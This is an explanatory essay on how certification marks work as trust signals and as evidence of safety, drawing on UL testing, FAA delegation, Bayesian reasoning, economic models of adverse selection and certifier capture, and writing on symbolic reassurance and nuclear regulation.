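# Certification as a trust signal and certification as evidence of safety

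## What certification is and the two jobs it does

Certification is a statement by an issuing body that a product, person or organisation meets a specified requirement. Electrical appliances, factories, food handlers and testing laboratories can be certified. An approval is permission from an authority to sell, use or release something. Approvals are often based on certification, but a certificate counts as permission only if a law or contract makes it so.

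A certificate can do two jobs. It can act as a trust signal, which is anything that makes people more willing to rely on a thing, whether or not the thing is safer. It can also serve as evidence of safety, meaning an observation that is more likely if the thing is safe than if it is unsafe. A certificate can do either job without the other. A seal that any shop can paste onto its website may reassure customers even though it is no evidence that the shop is safe, and a rigorous inspection can provide good evidence but reassure nobody because nobody has heard of it. Much of the dispute over certification is about whether approvals that authorities grant partly to win public acceptance still track the real risk.

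Certificates exist because most people cannot check products and services for themselves. A customer of an unfamiliar web shop cannot see how it stores card details. A passenger cannot read an airliner's flight-control software, and someone using an AI model cannot run the thousands of trials that might reveal how it misbehaves. *Intermediaries Revisited* (2011), a paper on private certifiers, argues that strangers who trade in enormous volumes can do little to judge one another's goods, and that without reliable intermediaries some of that trade would go wrong or never happen.

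Early demand for product testing came from people who stood to lose money. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, proposed a testing laboratory to the fire insurers he met there. Two insurance associations funded it, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us*, and it became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Insurers turned to UL again when stunt pilots kept crashing insured aircraft. At the request of an association of aircraft underwriters, UL employed 33 inspectors between 1921 and 1925 to register pilots and certify aeroplanes (Negroni, 2019, *A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA*). In both cases the party that asked for the inspection would have lost money if it was done badly, which is not usually true today.

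### The steps behind one mark

A handheld hair dryer sold in the United States with a UL mark is an example of a certified product. It contains an uninsulated live wire with a fan behind it, and people use it beside sinks and baths.

The requirement comes from UL 859, a standard published by UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit that since 2022 has been separate from UL Solutions, the business that tests and certifies products. Anyone may propose a change to a standard or comment on one, but only members of a technical committee vote. UL Standards & Engagement's *Safety Standards* lists manufacturers among those members, alongside consumers, regulators and others. Manufacturers therefore help write the test their own products must pass. They know the products best, but they also have an interest in what the test leaves out. Since 1991, UL 859 has required protection against shock if a plugged-in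 dryer falls into water, whether its switch is on or off. Manufacturers meet this requirement with a block-shaped plug that cuts the current in a fraction of a second.

Every later step in the chain depends on what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the safety of the cord but not the heating element cannot give confidence in the pot. Similarly, the immersion plug on a hair dryer does not protect against fires or burns. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) records five deaths from 2008 and 2010 in which a dryer set fire to a couch or mattress or caused burns.

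A laboratory then tests the dryer. This can be UL Solutions or a competitor such as Intertek or CSA, which may test to the same standard. The Commission counted 16 suppliers of dryers listed under UL 859 in UL's directory and 42 in Intertek's. The test produces a report. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish this report from the attestation, the formal statement that the product meets the requirement, which comes only after someone has reviewed the evidence and made a decision.

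In applicant-pays certification, the manufacturer chooses and pays the organisation that judges its product. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in its *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, advises manufacturers to ask one or more laboratories for a quotation of time and price. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2023), the company also bills the applicant for later inspections, travel and the investigation of any failure. OSHA insists that the laboratories it recognises have "complete independence" from manufacturers and vendors, but this evidently does not prevent them from depending on manufacturers' fees. UL's *Follow-Up Services*, a page for clients, promises "a mutually beneficial relationship" with the inspector's firm. This is ordinary commercial language and doesn't show that any inspector was lenient with a client, though it does show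 why people worry about the arrangement.

UL Solutions decides whether the dryer qualifies. A manufacturer that disagrees with an inspector may appeal, but the appeal also goes to UL Solutions.

The buyer sees a certification mark, which is a sign that someone granted a certificate. UL owns its mark and controls the labels, even though it does not pay to print them. It has reason to guard them because counterfeiters copy the mark. A joint programme with US customs led to the seizure of about 1.8 million products with counterfeit UL marks, including extension cords and strings of holiday lights.

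A genuine certification mark signals more than the certifier promises, which is that the product met certain requirements and that someone keeps checking. UL Solutions calls its marks a "recognized symbol of trust", and OSHA tells employers that they can generally rely on a recognised laboratory's mark as evidence that a product "is safe for use in the workplace". Yet UL's service terms forbid manufacturers to state or imply in advertising that UL guarantees any aspect of the product, its performance or its "safety".

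Most of the checking takes place at the factory. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, take a sample from the production line and compare it with the specification. If something differs, they issue a "variation notice". They may also buy samples in shops. When the manufacturer reports a possible hazard to a government agency, it must also tell UL Solutions. The manufacturer must still do its own testing, and the terms describe the inspections as a supplement to its quality control.

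If a product fails, UL Solutions can order the manufacturer to correct it, remove the mark or stop selling it. UL Solutions can end the agreement immediately if the manufacturer defaults. Either side can also end it without giving a reason, on thirty days' notice, so a dissatisfied manufacturer can switch to another laboratory.

Certifiers also need oversight. Accreditation is a formal finding by an outside body that a laboratory or certifier is competent. OSHA does a version of this for products that employers use at work, auditing the laboratories it recognises and requiring them to apply for renewal every five years. Regulators can also withdraw recognition. In its *Notice of Intent to Begin Proceedings to Withdraw Recognition* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, told the test laboratory UL-CCIC that it intended to start proceedings to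 withdraw the laboratory's recognition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) notes that accreditation is not compulsory for certifiers and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

### Who makes the statement

The hair dryer is an example of independent certification, in which a body separate from both maker and user vouches for the product. Specialists often reserve the word "certification" for this arrangement and call a maker's own statement a "supplier's declaration of conformity". The word has a broader meaning in law and everyday speech. That meaning is more useful here because the public sees all of these statements in much the same form.

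In self-certification, the maker itself declares that its product meets the requirement. Cars in the United States are certified this way. According to NHTSA (2020), the federal road-safety agency, the law requires a vehicle to comply with the federal safety standards and a manufacturer "exercising reasonable care" to certify that it does. NHTSA does not certify vehicles. It crash-tests a limited number each year, according to SEMA, a trade association for car parts. SEMA also says that "DOT-approved" (after the Department of Transportation) is not a legal term, because the agency has no authority to approve equipment. Europe's CE mark is also a manufacturer's declaration, and OSHA warns that the rules behind it may or may not concern safety. The CE mark can appear next to a UL mark on an appliance and look like the same kind of certification.

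Self-certification is not necessarily weak. Carnahan and Phelps consider it suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with products that don't meet the standard. A defective car can do serious harm, so the American system relies heavily on penalties and recalls.

In delegated certification, a regulator assigns certification work to the manufacturer's own staff but keeps the legal authority. Airline passengers rely on this system because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers to do much of the work of showing that their aircraft comply. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified this way. The FAA delegates the work largely because of cost. Negroni reports that the agency's acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking it back would require another $1.8 billion and 10,000 more employees.

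A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that a regulator could not feasibly second-guess every design decision, but argues that if people assume the government has approved everything on sale, companies have less reason to earn trust by investing in safety. On this view, delegation leaves the public with less oversight than it imagines and spares firms the scrutiny they would face if nobody claimed to oversee them. The commentary argues from incentives and offers no measurements, so the size of the effect remains unknown. Researchers can test its premise that official approval changes how carefully people look.

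An agency can rely on private staff either by delegating its authority to them or by recognizing an outside laboratory. A Boeing engineer with delegated powers acts for the FAA, while a recognized laboratory acts on its own behalf. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* notice, which renewed one laboratory's recognition, states that recognition "is not a delegation" of government authority.

Government approval means that the authority itself gives permission. For example, state and local governments run certification programmes for fairground rides. Where the law requires a certificate before a ride can open, the certificate works as an approval.

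These arrangements can overlap. OSHA requires a recognised laboratory's certificate for 39 types of product used at work, which turns a private mark into something close to a licence. A New York City law of March 2023 does the same for electric bicycles by requiring certification to UL standards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2011 rule on hair dryers, by contrast, does not require certification. It makes immersion protection in effect compulsory by classing a dryer without it as a "substantial product hazard".

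### What the statement covers

A certificate may concern a product, a management process or an organisation. The mark on the dryer concerns the dryer. A certificate to ISO 9001 concerns the way a company manages quality, including whether it finds out what customers and the law require, monitors its output, deals with complaints and corrects its errors. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, explains that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, "not for its products". Certification should give confidence that the company can consistently supply goods that conform, but it does not guarantee that every item will. A dryer factory could therefore hold the certificate even if no outside laboratory had ever tested one of its dryers in water.

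Accreditation certifies that an organisation is competent to do a certain kind of work. It does not cover each thing the organisation works on. OSHA, for example, says that its recognition of a laboratory is not an endorsement of the equipment the laboratory certifies.

The public often takes all of these certificates to mean "safe", because they all use the word "certified" and a logo seldom has room to show what the certificate covers. The standards bodies clearly expect this mistake. The joint statement on ISO 9001 has a section on what the certificate does not mean, and ISO, which writes standards but does not certify anyone, forbids using its logo in connection with certification.

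### Three questions to ask of a certificate

People who argue about whether a certificate "works" may have any of these questions in mind:

- Does the certificate change what people believe or do?
- Are certified things safer than uncertified ones?
- Does certification make things safer?

An experiment that shows shoppers a page with and without a seal can measure how the seal affects their beliefs and behaviour, but not whether certified things are safer or whether certification makes them safer. Finding out whether they are safer requires comparing the accident or fraud records of certified and uncertified things. This comparison helps a buyer, who only needs to know which to choose, and it is the basis of the formal test of whether a certificate is informative. But it does not show that certification caused any difference, because the safer firms may have been the ones that applied. Policymakers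 need to know whether certification makes things safer, which requires a comparison with what the same things would have been like without it.

Hair dryers show how hard that last comparison is, even when deaths fall sharply. From 1980 to 1986, before UL 859 required any immersion protection, the Commission received reports of 110 electrocutions from dryers in water, or 15.7 a year. The average fell to 9.75 after a partial requirement took effect in 1987, and to 1.71 after the full one in 1991. Between 1998 and 2007, with most of the old dryers gone, it was 0.3. The timing and the known mechanism of the plug make it very likely that the requirement saved lives, though bathroom sockets that cut the current themselves probably caused some of the fall. It is less clear how much certification contributed, because the figures do not separate the effect of the standard from that of the laboratories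 and marks that helped to enforce it, and they do not compare certified dryers with uncertified ones.

An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. A town has ten climbing gyms. Five are careful and have one injury per 10,000 visits, and five are careless and have four injuries per 10,000 visits. When a new safety seal appears, the careful gyms ignore it because they are sure of their reputation. The careless gyms apply and have to replace their worn ropes to qualify, which lowers their rate to three injuries per 10,000 visits. Newcomers then choose the gyms that display the seal. Certification has made five gyms safer, but it has also led newcomers to gyms with three times the injury rate of the others. If the careful gyms had applied instead, with ropes already good enough to pass, the seal would have led newcomers to the safer gyms without improving any of them.

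## When a certificate carries information about safety

Whether a certification mark should make a buyer more confident depends on how often safe products carry it and how often unsafe ones do. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives the exact condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Edelman, an economist then at Harvard Business School, was studying website seals, but the derivation applies to any certificate.

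### The condition from Bayes' rule

Let P(safe) be the probability that a product is safe before the buyer looks for a mark, and P(safe | certified) the probability once the buyer has seen one. "Safe" here means that the risk is below whatever level the buyer will accept. Bayes' rule gives:

P(safe | certified) = P(safe) × P(certified | safe) / P(certified)

The mark therefore raises the probability of safety only if safe products hold it more often than products in general do. The rate for products in general is an average of the rates for safe and unsafe ones, so the condition comes down to this:

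P(certified | safe) > P(certified | unsafe)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a safe product holds the certificate divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. The certificate is evidence of safety if the ratio is above 1, uninformative if it is exactly 1, and a reason for caution if it is below 1. The ratio is easiest to use with odds, because multiplying the odds of safety before seeing the certificate by the ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

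Suppose that 90% of products are safe, so the odds that a product is safe are 9 to 1, and that every maker applies for certification. A lax test passes 95% of safe products and 60% of unsafe ones. Passing multiplies the odds by the ratio of those rates, 95/60 or about 1.58, which raises them to 14.25 to 1. A certified product is then 93.4% likely to be safe. A strict test passes 80% of safe products and 5% of unsafe ones. Its ratio is 16, so a certified product is 99.3% likely to be safe. The chance that a certified product is unsafe is therefore 6.6% under the lax test and 0.7% under the strict one.

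Now suppose that makers choose whether to apply for the lax test, and that 20% of the safe makers and 40% of the unsafe ones do. A safe product holds the certificate with probability 0.20 × 0.95, or 0.19, and an unsafe one with probability 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24. The ratio falls to 0.79, and a certified product is only 87.7% likely to be safe, which makes it less likely to be safe than a product picked at random. Testing raises the share that are safe from 82% of applicants to 87.7% of those who pass, but this doesn't fully offset the higher application rate among unsafe makers.

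The table shows what happens to 1,000 products, of which 900 are safe. In the last row, the same self-selected applicants take the strict test.

| Test and applicants | Safe products certified | Unsafe products certified | Likelihood ratio | Certified products that are safe | Uncertified products that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax, everyone applies | 855 | 60 | 1.58 | 93.4% | 52.9% |
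| Strict, everyone applies | 720 | 5 | 16 | 99.3% | 65.5% |
| Lax, 20% of safe and 40% of unsafe makers apply | 171 | 24 | 0.79 | 87.7% | 90.6% |
| Strict, 20% of safe and 40% of unsafe makers apply | 144 | 2 | 8 | 98.6% | 88.5% |

When everyone applies for a lax test, the absence of a certification mark is much more informative than its presence, because nearly all safe products have one. A missing mark is only weak evidence that a product is unsafe when few apply.

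The likelihood ratio is the product of two ratios, one for applying and one for passing. For the lax test the passing ratio is 1.58, so the certificate becomes evidence against safety once unsafe makers are more than 1.58 times as likely to apply as safe ones. For the strict test that threshold is 16. A buyer who knows how rigorous a test is but not who takes it cannot tell how strong the certificate is as evidence of safety.

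Researchers seldom know what share of all unsafe products holds a certificate. Edelman proves that they can instead ask an equivalent question: are certified products safe more often than uncertified ones? (The printed appendix reverses one inequality sign, but its algebra gives this result.) In the table, the likelihood ratio is below 1 only in the row where certified products are safe less often than uncertified ones.

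### Who applies

Adverse selection occurs when worse candidates tend to seek a certificate more often than better ones. The idea comes from the economics of hidden quality. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a used-car market in which only the owners know how good their cars are. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, both must sell at the same price.

In a dollar version of Akerlof's model, cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value below $1,000. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners withdraw the better cars, and the rest are worth an average of about $560 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even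 though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof names several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. Certification belongs on the list because it can separate good sellers from bad ones and let them charge different prices. But sellers decide whether to seek a certificate, and they know more about themselves than the certifier does. Akerlof describes a similar difficulty in health insurance, where the people most willing to pay a high premium are those most certain they will need treatment.

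In an earlier draft with the same title, Edelman (2006) sets out when a website gains from buying a seal. It does so if the following product exceeds the yearly cost of the seal:

visitors per year × profit per sale × share of visitors who take the seal at face value × rise in those visitors' chance of buying

Suppose an obscure shop has 100,000 visitors a year and makes a profit of $10 on each sale. If a fifth of the visitors trust seals, and a seal makes them two percentage points more likely to buy, the seal adds $4,000 to its yearly profit. Visitors to a famous shop with the same traffic already trust it, so a seal might make that fifth only a tenth of a point more likely to buy, which adds $200. If the fee is $1,000, only the obscure shop applies. Obscure shops are not necessarily dishonest, but dishonest shops seldom stay famous for long, so a seal that mainly helps unknown sellers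 will tend to attract more than its share of dishonest ones.

Certification requirements can deter both untrustworthy and trustworthy firms. Edelman notes that firms with borderline practices may have to change them to qualify, while some trustworthy firms have complex operations and expensive lawyers, which make it costly to prove that they comply. Whether a particular certificate suffers from adverse selection is therefore an empirical question. In Edelman's data, sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, which suggests that adverse selection can be severe.

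Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains that a signal separates good candidates from bad only if it costs the bad ones more. In Spence's example, workers produce either 1 or 2 units of value, and employers cannot tell which is which. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones half as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers find it worth reaching, so employers are right to treat it as a sign of productivity. Everyone would reach a level below 1 unit, and no one would reach a level above 2.

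Certification deters unsafe makers mainly through the chance of failing. Suppose an application costs $1,000 and the certificate is worth $5,000 to any maker. An unsafe maker has a 60% chance of passing the lax test, so an attempt is worth $3,000 on average and the maker applies. Its chance of passing the strict test is only 5%, so an attempt is worth $250 and it doesn't apply. A safe maker applies for either test, because an attempt is worth $4,750 on average under the lax test and $4,000 under the strict one. A strict test therefore discourages unsafe makers from applying as well as screening those who do. Free retakes would undo this wherever passing is partly luck, because an unsafe maker could keep trying until it passed.

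A flat fee does not separate safe applicants from unsafe ones, since everybody pays the same. Making the process more burdensome does not necessarily help either. In Spence's example, raising the required education from 1.1 units to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and only increases the burden on the productive ones. The process must also be harder for applicants who are unsafe, not just for those who are weaker in some other way. Spence observes that a signal may work for one sort of ability and not for another. By the same reasoning, a certificate that requires a lot of paperwork may show only that the holder can afford a compliance department.

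Spence assumes that education does not raise productivity, so in his model it only sorts workers. Certification can also affect what makers produce. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality and find that a certifier strengthens the incentive to make good products, though quality remains below what sellers would choose if buyers had full information.

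### What a certifier gains by revealing little, or by lying

So far the certifier has had no interests of its own. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) considers a self-interested certifier that knows each seller's quality and chooses what to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

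An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the values of goods to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and testing costs nothing. If the certifier publishes the exact value of each good, its most profitable fee is $25. Sellers whose goods are worth more than $50 pay it, and the rest sell uncertified at their average value of $25. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller. Now suppose it publishes only a pass mark that almost every good can earn, and buyers assume that a good without the mark is worthless. Goods with the mark sell at the overall average of $50. Sellers will pay a fee of just under $50 to keep buyers from assuming their goods are worthless, so the certifier earns nearly four times as much, while buyers learn almost nothing.

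Pass/fail certificates are common. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers withhold detail, notes that Underwriters Laboratories and similar certifiers typically keep exact test results confidential. It also contrasts the voluntary American Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance has met a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives the appliance's expected energy consumption and cost. Middling firms that would avoid an exact score may agree to a pass/fail test, and the public then learns something about them, so a simple pass can have a more innocent purpose than it does for Lizzeri's monopolist. However, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a planner who cared about the whole market could do better by raising the standard.

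The certifier in Lizzeri's model may be uninformative, but it does not lie. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models a certifier that can. Certifier capture occurs when a certifier drifts towards serving those it certifies instead of those who rely on the certificate, and Strausz models it as a bribe. Buyers in the model discover a good's true quality after using it, and if the certificate was false, they never trust that certifier again.

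The same goods and the same $25 fee illustrate the temptation. A seller with a worthless good gets $25 for it uncertified, and would get $100 with a false top rating, so the seller will pay a bribe of up to $75. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 per good from honest work. It stays honest only if the future business it would lose is worth at least $75 today, or six goods' worth of average profit. Strausz's general condition is:

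δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

Here p is the fee and c is the cost of a test, both as fractions of the value of the best good. The certifier values income one period later at δ times income now, and λ is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the certifier. In the example p is 0.25, c is 0 and λ is 1, so δ must be at least 0.86. If half of a bribe's value is lost because it has to be paid in favours instead of cash, a δ of 0.75 is enough.

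In this model, a certifier stays honest to protect its future profits. A certifier that earns barely more than its costs has little to lose, and Strausz shows that an impatient one may have to charge more than an ordinary monopolist would before buyers can trust it. Strausz argues that the 2002 US law restricting accounting firms from selling consulting to the companies they audit may make capture more likely, because an honest auditor now has less future income to protect. Congress passed the law after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had certified false accounts and allegedly received lucrative extra work in return. Strausz's argument holds only for income that the auditor would lose by cheating. If a client awards consulting contracts in return for lenient audits, the restriction removes that incentive to cheat.

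### Why an uninformative mark can survive

Edelman offers two models of why a worthless mark may last for a long time or indefinitely, even though in principle users should learn to ignore it, firms should stop paying for it and the certifier should close.

In one model, users learn slowly. They initially know the certifier's minimum standard, and each year they update their belief to a weighted average of last year's belief and the current standard. Suppose sites are spread evenly on a quality scale from 0 to 100, the certifier initially requires a score of 80, and users rely on the seal while they believe the minimum is at least 50. The certifier then lowers its standard to 30. If users give 90% of the weight to their old belief, they keep trusting the seal for eight years. During that time, the certifier can certify 70% of sites instead of 20% and collect three and a half times the fees.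 If users gave equal weight to their old belief and the current standard, their trust would last only one year.

The model implies that a certifier's early members should be its best, which is plausible because a new seal has no reputation for a bad firm to exploit. Learning is slow in the model because harm may come late, its cause may be unclear, and the certifier has little incentive to explain what it checks. But slow learning alone doesn't make certified sites worse than uncertified ones. Even after the standard falls to 30, the certified sites are better than average. For the ratio to drop below 1, some good sites must also not apply.

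Edelman's other model does not depend on users learning. New users keep arriving, and some believe that every certified site is trustworthy. Experienced users ignore the seal but don't punish a site for showing it. The seal therefore pays for itself as long as there are enough newcomers, even if all experienced users know it is worthless. The model fits a young, growing market better than a settled one, and Edelman presents it as a way to understand who buys seals, not to predict where the market will end up.

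A certifier's backers may also want it for other reasons. Large companies founded TRUSTe partly because they preferred private certification to possible federal privacy rules, and Edelman suggests they might keep it going as long as it helped them avoid those rules.

### When reputation, liability and competition keep certifiers honest

Defenders of private certification argue that a certifier depends on its reputation, since nobody will pay for a mark that buyers do not believe. Strausz's model supports them, provided that buyers find out about false certificates and that the certifier cares about the future and expects a good deal of profitable business. Strausz also considers documented cases of capture relatively rare, and notes that Andersen lost its credibility and went bankrupt once the public knew about Enron.

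When certificates concern safety, the weak point is usually whether buyers find out that a certificate was false. In Strausz's model, they learn the truth about a product by using it. But Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research, point out that even experienced consumers may be unable to trace a failure to a defect, as when a car's brakes wear out early or a hospital patient does badly. Experience also helps little with things people rarely buy, such as heart surgery. A product that kills one user in 100,000 will seem safe to almost everyone who owns it. If false certificates came to light only one time in ten, the certifier in the example would need future business worth $750, rather than $75, to resist the same bribe.

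For a certificate to carry information about safety, users must also be able to leave the certifier. *Intermediaries Revisited* argues that an established certifier is protected by the cost of switching to another and by the years a newcomer needs to build a reputation. It can therefore save money by relaxing its checks, up to the point where users would rather risk going elsewhere. On this account, occasional failures are normal for successful certifiers. The paper describes nonprofit and mutual forms of organisation as somewhat promising because they limit how much anyone can gain from relaxing checks, but it does not recommend that governments require them.

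Reputation can even make a certifier less accurate, because applicants respond to it as well as buyers. According to *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, greater accuracy attracts good sellers but sometimes drives away bad ones, who also pay fees. A monopoly certifier's profit can therefore start to fall as it becomes known for accuracy, and the certifier may then choose to be less accurate.

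Liability would make a false certificate costly even to a certifier that doesn't care about the future. Edelman observes that a seal company earns a fee only when it certifies a site, and that its mistakes cost it little. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, much as UL's terms forbid any suggestion that it guarantees safety. Edelman proposes holding certifiers liable when they fall short of reasonable care. But *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, presents a model in which, if organisations must have a certificate whatever it costs, increasing the certifier's liability can reduce the trust that outsiders place in it, whereas liability on the organisation that makes the false statement deters lying and increases trust. Spence's condition is another reason to make the manufacturer pay. A promise to compensate injured customers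 costs the maker of a dangerous product much more than the maker of a safe one, so a maker that can afford to keep the promise is also giving evidence of safety.

Models differ on how competition between certifiers affects what they reveal and whether they stay honest. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, because each can win business by telling buyers more than its rivals do. In Strausz's model, rivals divide the future income that keeps each of them honest. If two certifiers shared the market equally at the same $25 fee, each would earn half as much per good on the market and would have to look twice as far ahead for honesty to be profitable. Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave a single honest certifier. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* finds that a second certifier improves discipline when each seller uses only one,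 but can make it worse when sellers collect several certificates.

Much of the disagreement depends on whose business certifiers are competing for. Sellers have a reason to seek a demanding mark, and certifiers have a reason to offer one, if buyers can tell it from an easy one. Otherwise, sellers will prefer the easiest mark, and applicant-pays certification lets them choose it. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under rules that, among other changes, stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

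All three kinds of discipline work better when failures become public. One buyer can rarely tell a dangerous product from an unlucky accident, but a body that collects reports from thousands of buyers often can. Edelman suggests that regulators could require certifiers to publish complaints about the firms they certify, or collect and count the complaints themselves, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. This would cost less than a new licensing system, and users could learn that a standard had fallen before relying on it for years.

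## How the aim of public acceptance can shape an approval

Certifiers that depend on fees may relax their checks to earn more, as the models of certifiers' incentives show. A public authority may be lenient for a different reason, because it wants people to accept a vaccine, a reactor or a new kind of vehicle. That aim is respectable, but there is dispute over whether an authority that pursues it still finds out how dangerous the product is.

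### The case for seeking acceptance

People who refuse a safe technology may be harmed by the alternative. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of parents in Germany and Britain who wrongly believed that the MMR vaccine was riskier than measles, and so exposed their own and other people's children to the disease. An accurate approval does not help people who are not persuaded by it. This is a reason for an authority to explain a favourable finding well, but not a reason to reach one, because the argument applies only once the authority knows that the technology is safer than what people would otherwise use.

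A mark can't guide buyers who don't notice it, however good the test behind it. In the previous section's invented market, when every maker applied, 10% of all products were unsafe, compared with 6.6% of those with the lax mark and 0.7% of those with the strict one. Suppose 1,000 people each buy one product. Those who notice the mark buy only marked products, and the rest choose at random. If 10% of buyers notice the strict mark, about 91 people buy an unsafe product. If 80% notice the lax mark, about 73 do. The strict mark would protect more people than that only if at least about 30% of buyers noticed it, so a certifier with a good test and a little-known mark may do more good by spending its next dollar on publicity.

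Visible oversight can also be a fair response to reasonable doubt. When legislation on self-driving cars failed in the US Congress, some senators distrusted the technology, its developers and its regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *What the autonomous vehicles industry should learn from the Boeing 737 Max crisis*, thought their suspicion was justified. People with such doubts need something they can judge. O'Neill points out that people who don't know an institution must rely on indirect signs of its honesty and competence, and that signs they cannot understand may lower their trust. Doctors protect themselves from liability by having patients sign incomprehensible consent forms, but patients might trust them more if they explained the treatment simply and honestly.

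### Reassurance, comfort and trustworthiness

The political scientist Murray Edelman asked why people who lose from a policy so often stay quiet. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguishes an interest in resources from an interest in symbols that suggest a threat is under control. *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) describes small, organised groups that have precise information and want tangible benefits, and a large, unorganised public that has rough information and responds to signs of protection. A government can satisfy both by giving the public a law and the organised groups the benefits. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the book at length in *a must read* (Econlib, 2010), including its claim that the most publicised provisions of a regulatory law are those that least affect who gets what.

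*The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (Edelman, 1973) argues that customers would demand public ownership or strict control if private gas and electricity companies raised their rates every year or two without supervision, but that few protest when a state commission permits the same increases. It reports that economists had found such commissions did little to keep rates low, yet most customers reasonably supposed that rates would be higher without them. This reassurance depends on ambiguity and widespread anxiety. A symbol will not satisfy people in a slum who ask for a traffic light, because they know whether they have got one. Officials need not lie to reassure the public, and Edelman thinks the most powerful symbols come from officials who believe in them.

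These examples concern prices, and a plane crash is harder to overlook than an overcharge. The theory is also difficult to test. Kling applied it to a planned US agency for protecting borrowers, and a reader objected that banks would be unlikely to fight a merely symbolic agency. Another reader suggested that the banks might only be pretending to fight. If both opposition and its absence count as support for the theory, testing it requires measures of protection that don't depend on political behaviour, such as accident rates.

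Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, sees audit as a way of producing comfort. In *The Audit Society*, he argues that the public demands more of audits than they can deliver, and that organisations formalise their work to make it auditable. Their internal control systems then take on a public role. Procedures are easier to check than results, and outsiders may confuse the two, as they may with an ISO 9001 certificate. Power does not want to abolish audits. He accepted in The Independent that there are strong tendencies towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight, but complained that a narrow kind of audit had displaced more local, face-to-face ways of holding people to account.

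In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill objects to the aim itself, saying that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. The proper aim is to trust the trustworthy and not the rest, which amounts to calibrated trust. A system of accountability can help by giving institutions a reason to behave well and giving outsiders evidence they can use, but O'Neill thinks that some systems do neither.

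O'Neill also observes that two or three decades of growing accountability coincided with falling trust in the polls, and infers that something is wrong with accountability as a remedy. This inference is the weakest part of the argument, because scandals could have caused both trends. According to Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, O'Neill had suggested in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures that the supposed crisis of trust might lie more in what people tell pollsters than in any real refusal to trust. The case for aiming at trustworthiness does not depend on the polls, because trusting a dangerous product harms the person who trusts it, whatever the national trend.

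O'Neill and the defenders of acceptance both want evidence that ordinary people can follow, and O'Neill rejects a division into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". They disagree about an approval that wins confidence without giving grounds for it. O'Neill considers such an approval worthless, whereas someone who cares only about uptake would call it a success.

### How the aim could bend an approval

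**One body promotes and regulates.** The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history by the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. Political leaders wanted reactors quickly, partly because they feared the Soviet Union would build them first. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby said "our great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation might kill the technology at birth.

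The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. It issued a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that a plant could run without undue risk, and it left unresolved safety questions until the owner applied to operate the plant. The technical reasons were that designs varied, engineers had little experience with power reactors, and nobody could yet write standards to fit every design. But the arrangement relied heavily on judgement, and refusing to license a half-built reactor would be expensive. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC granted the permit despite the reservations of its own panel of outside experts. Walker and Wellock see the decision as a sign that the wish to promote private development could influence the agency's judgement of safety.

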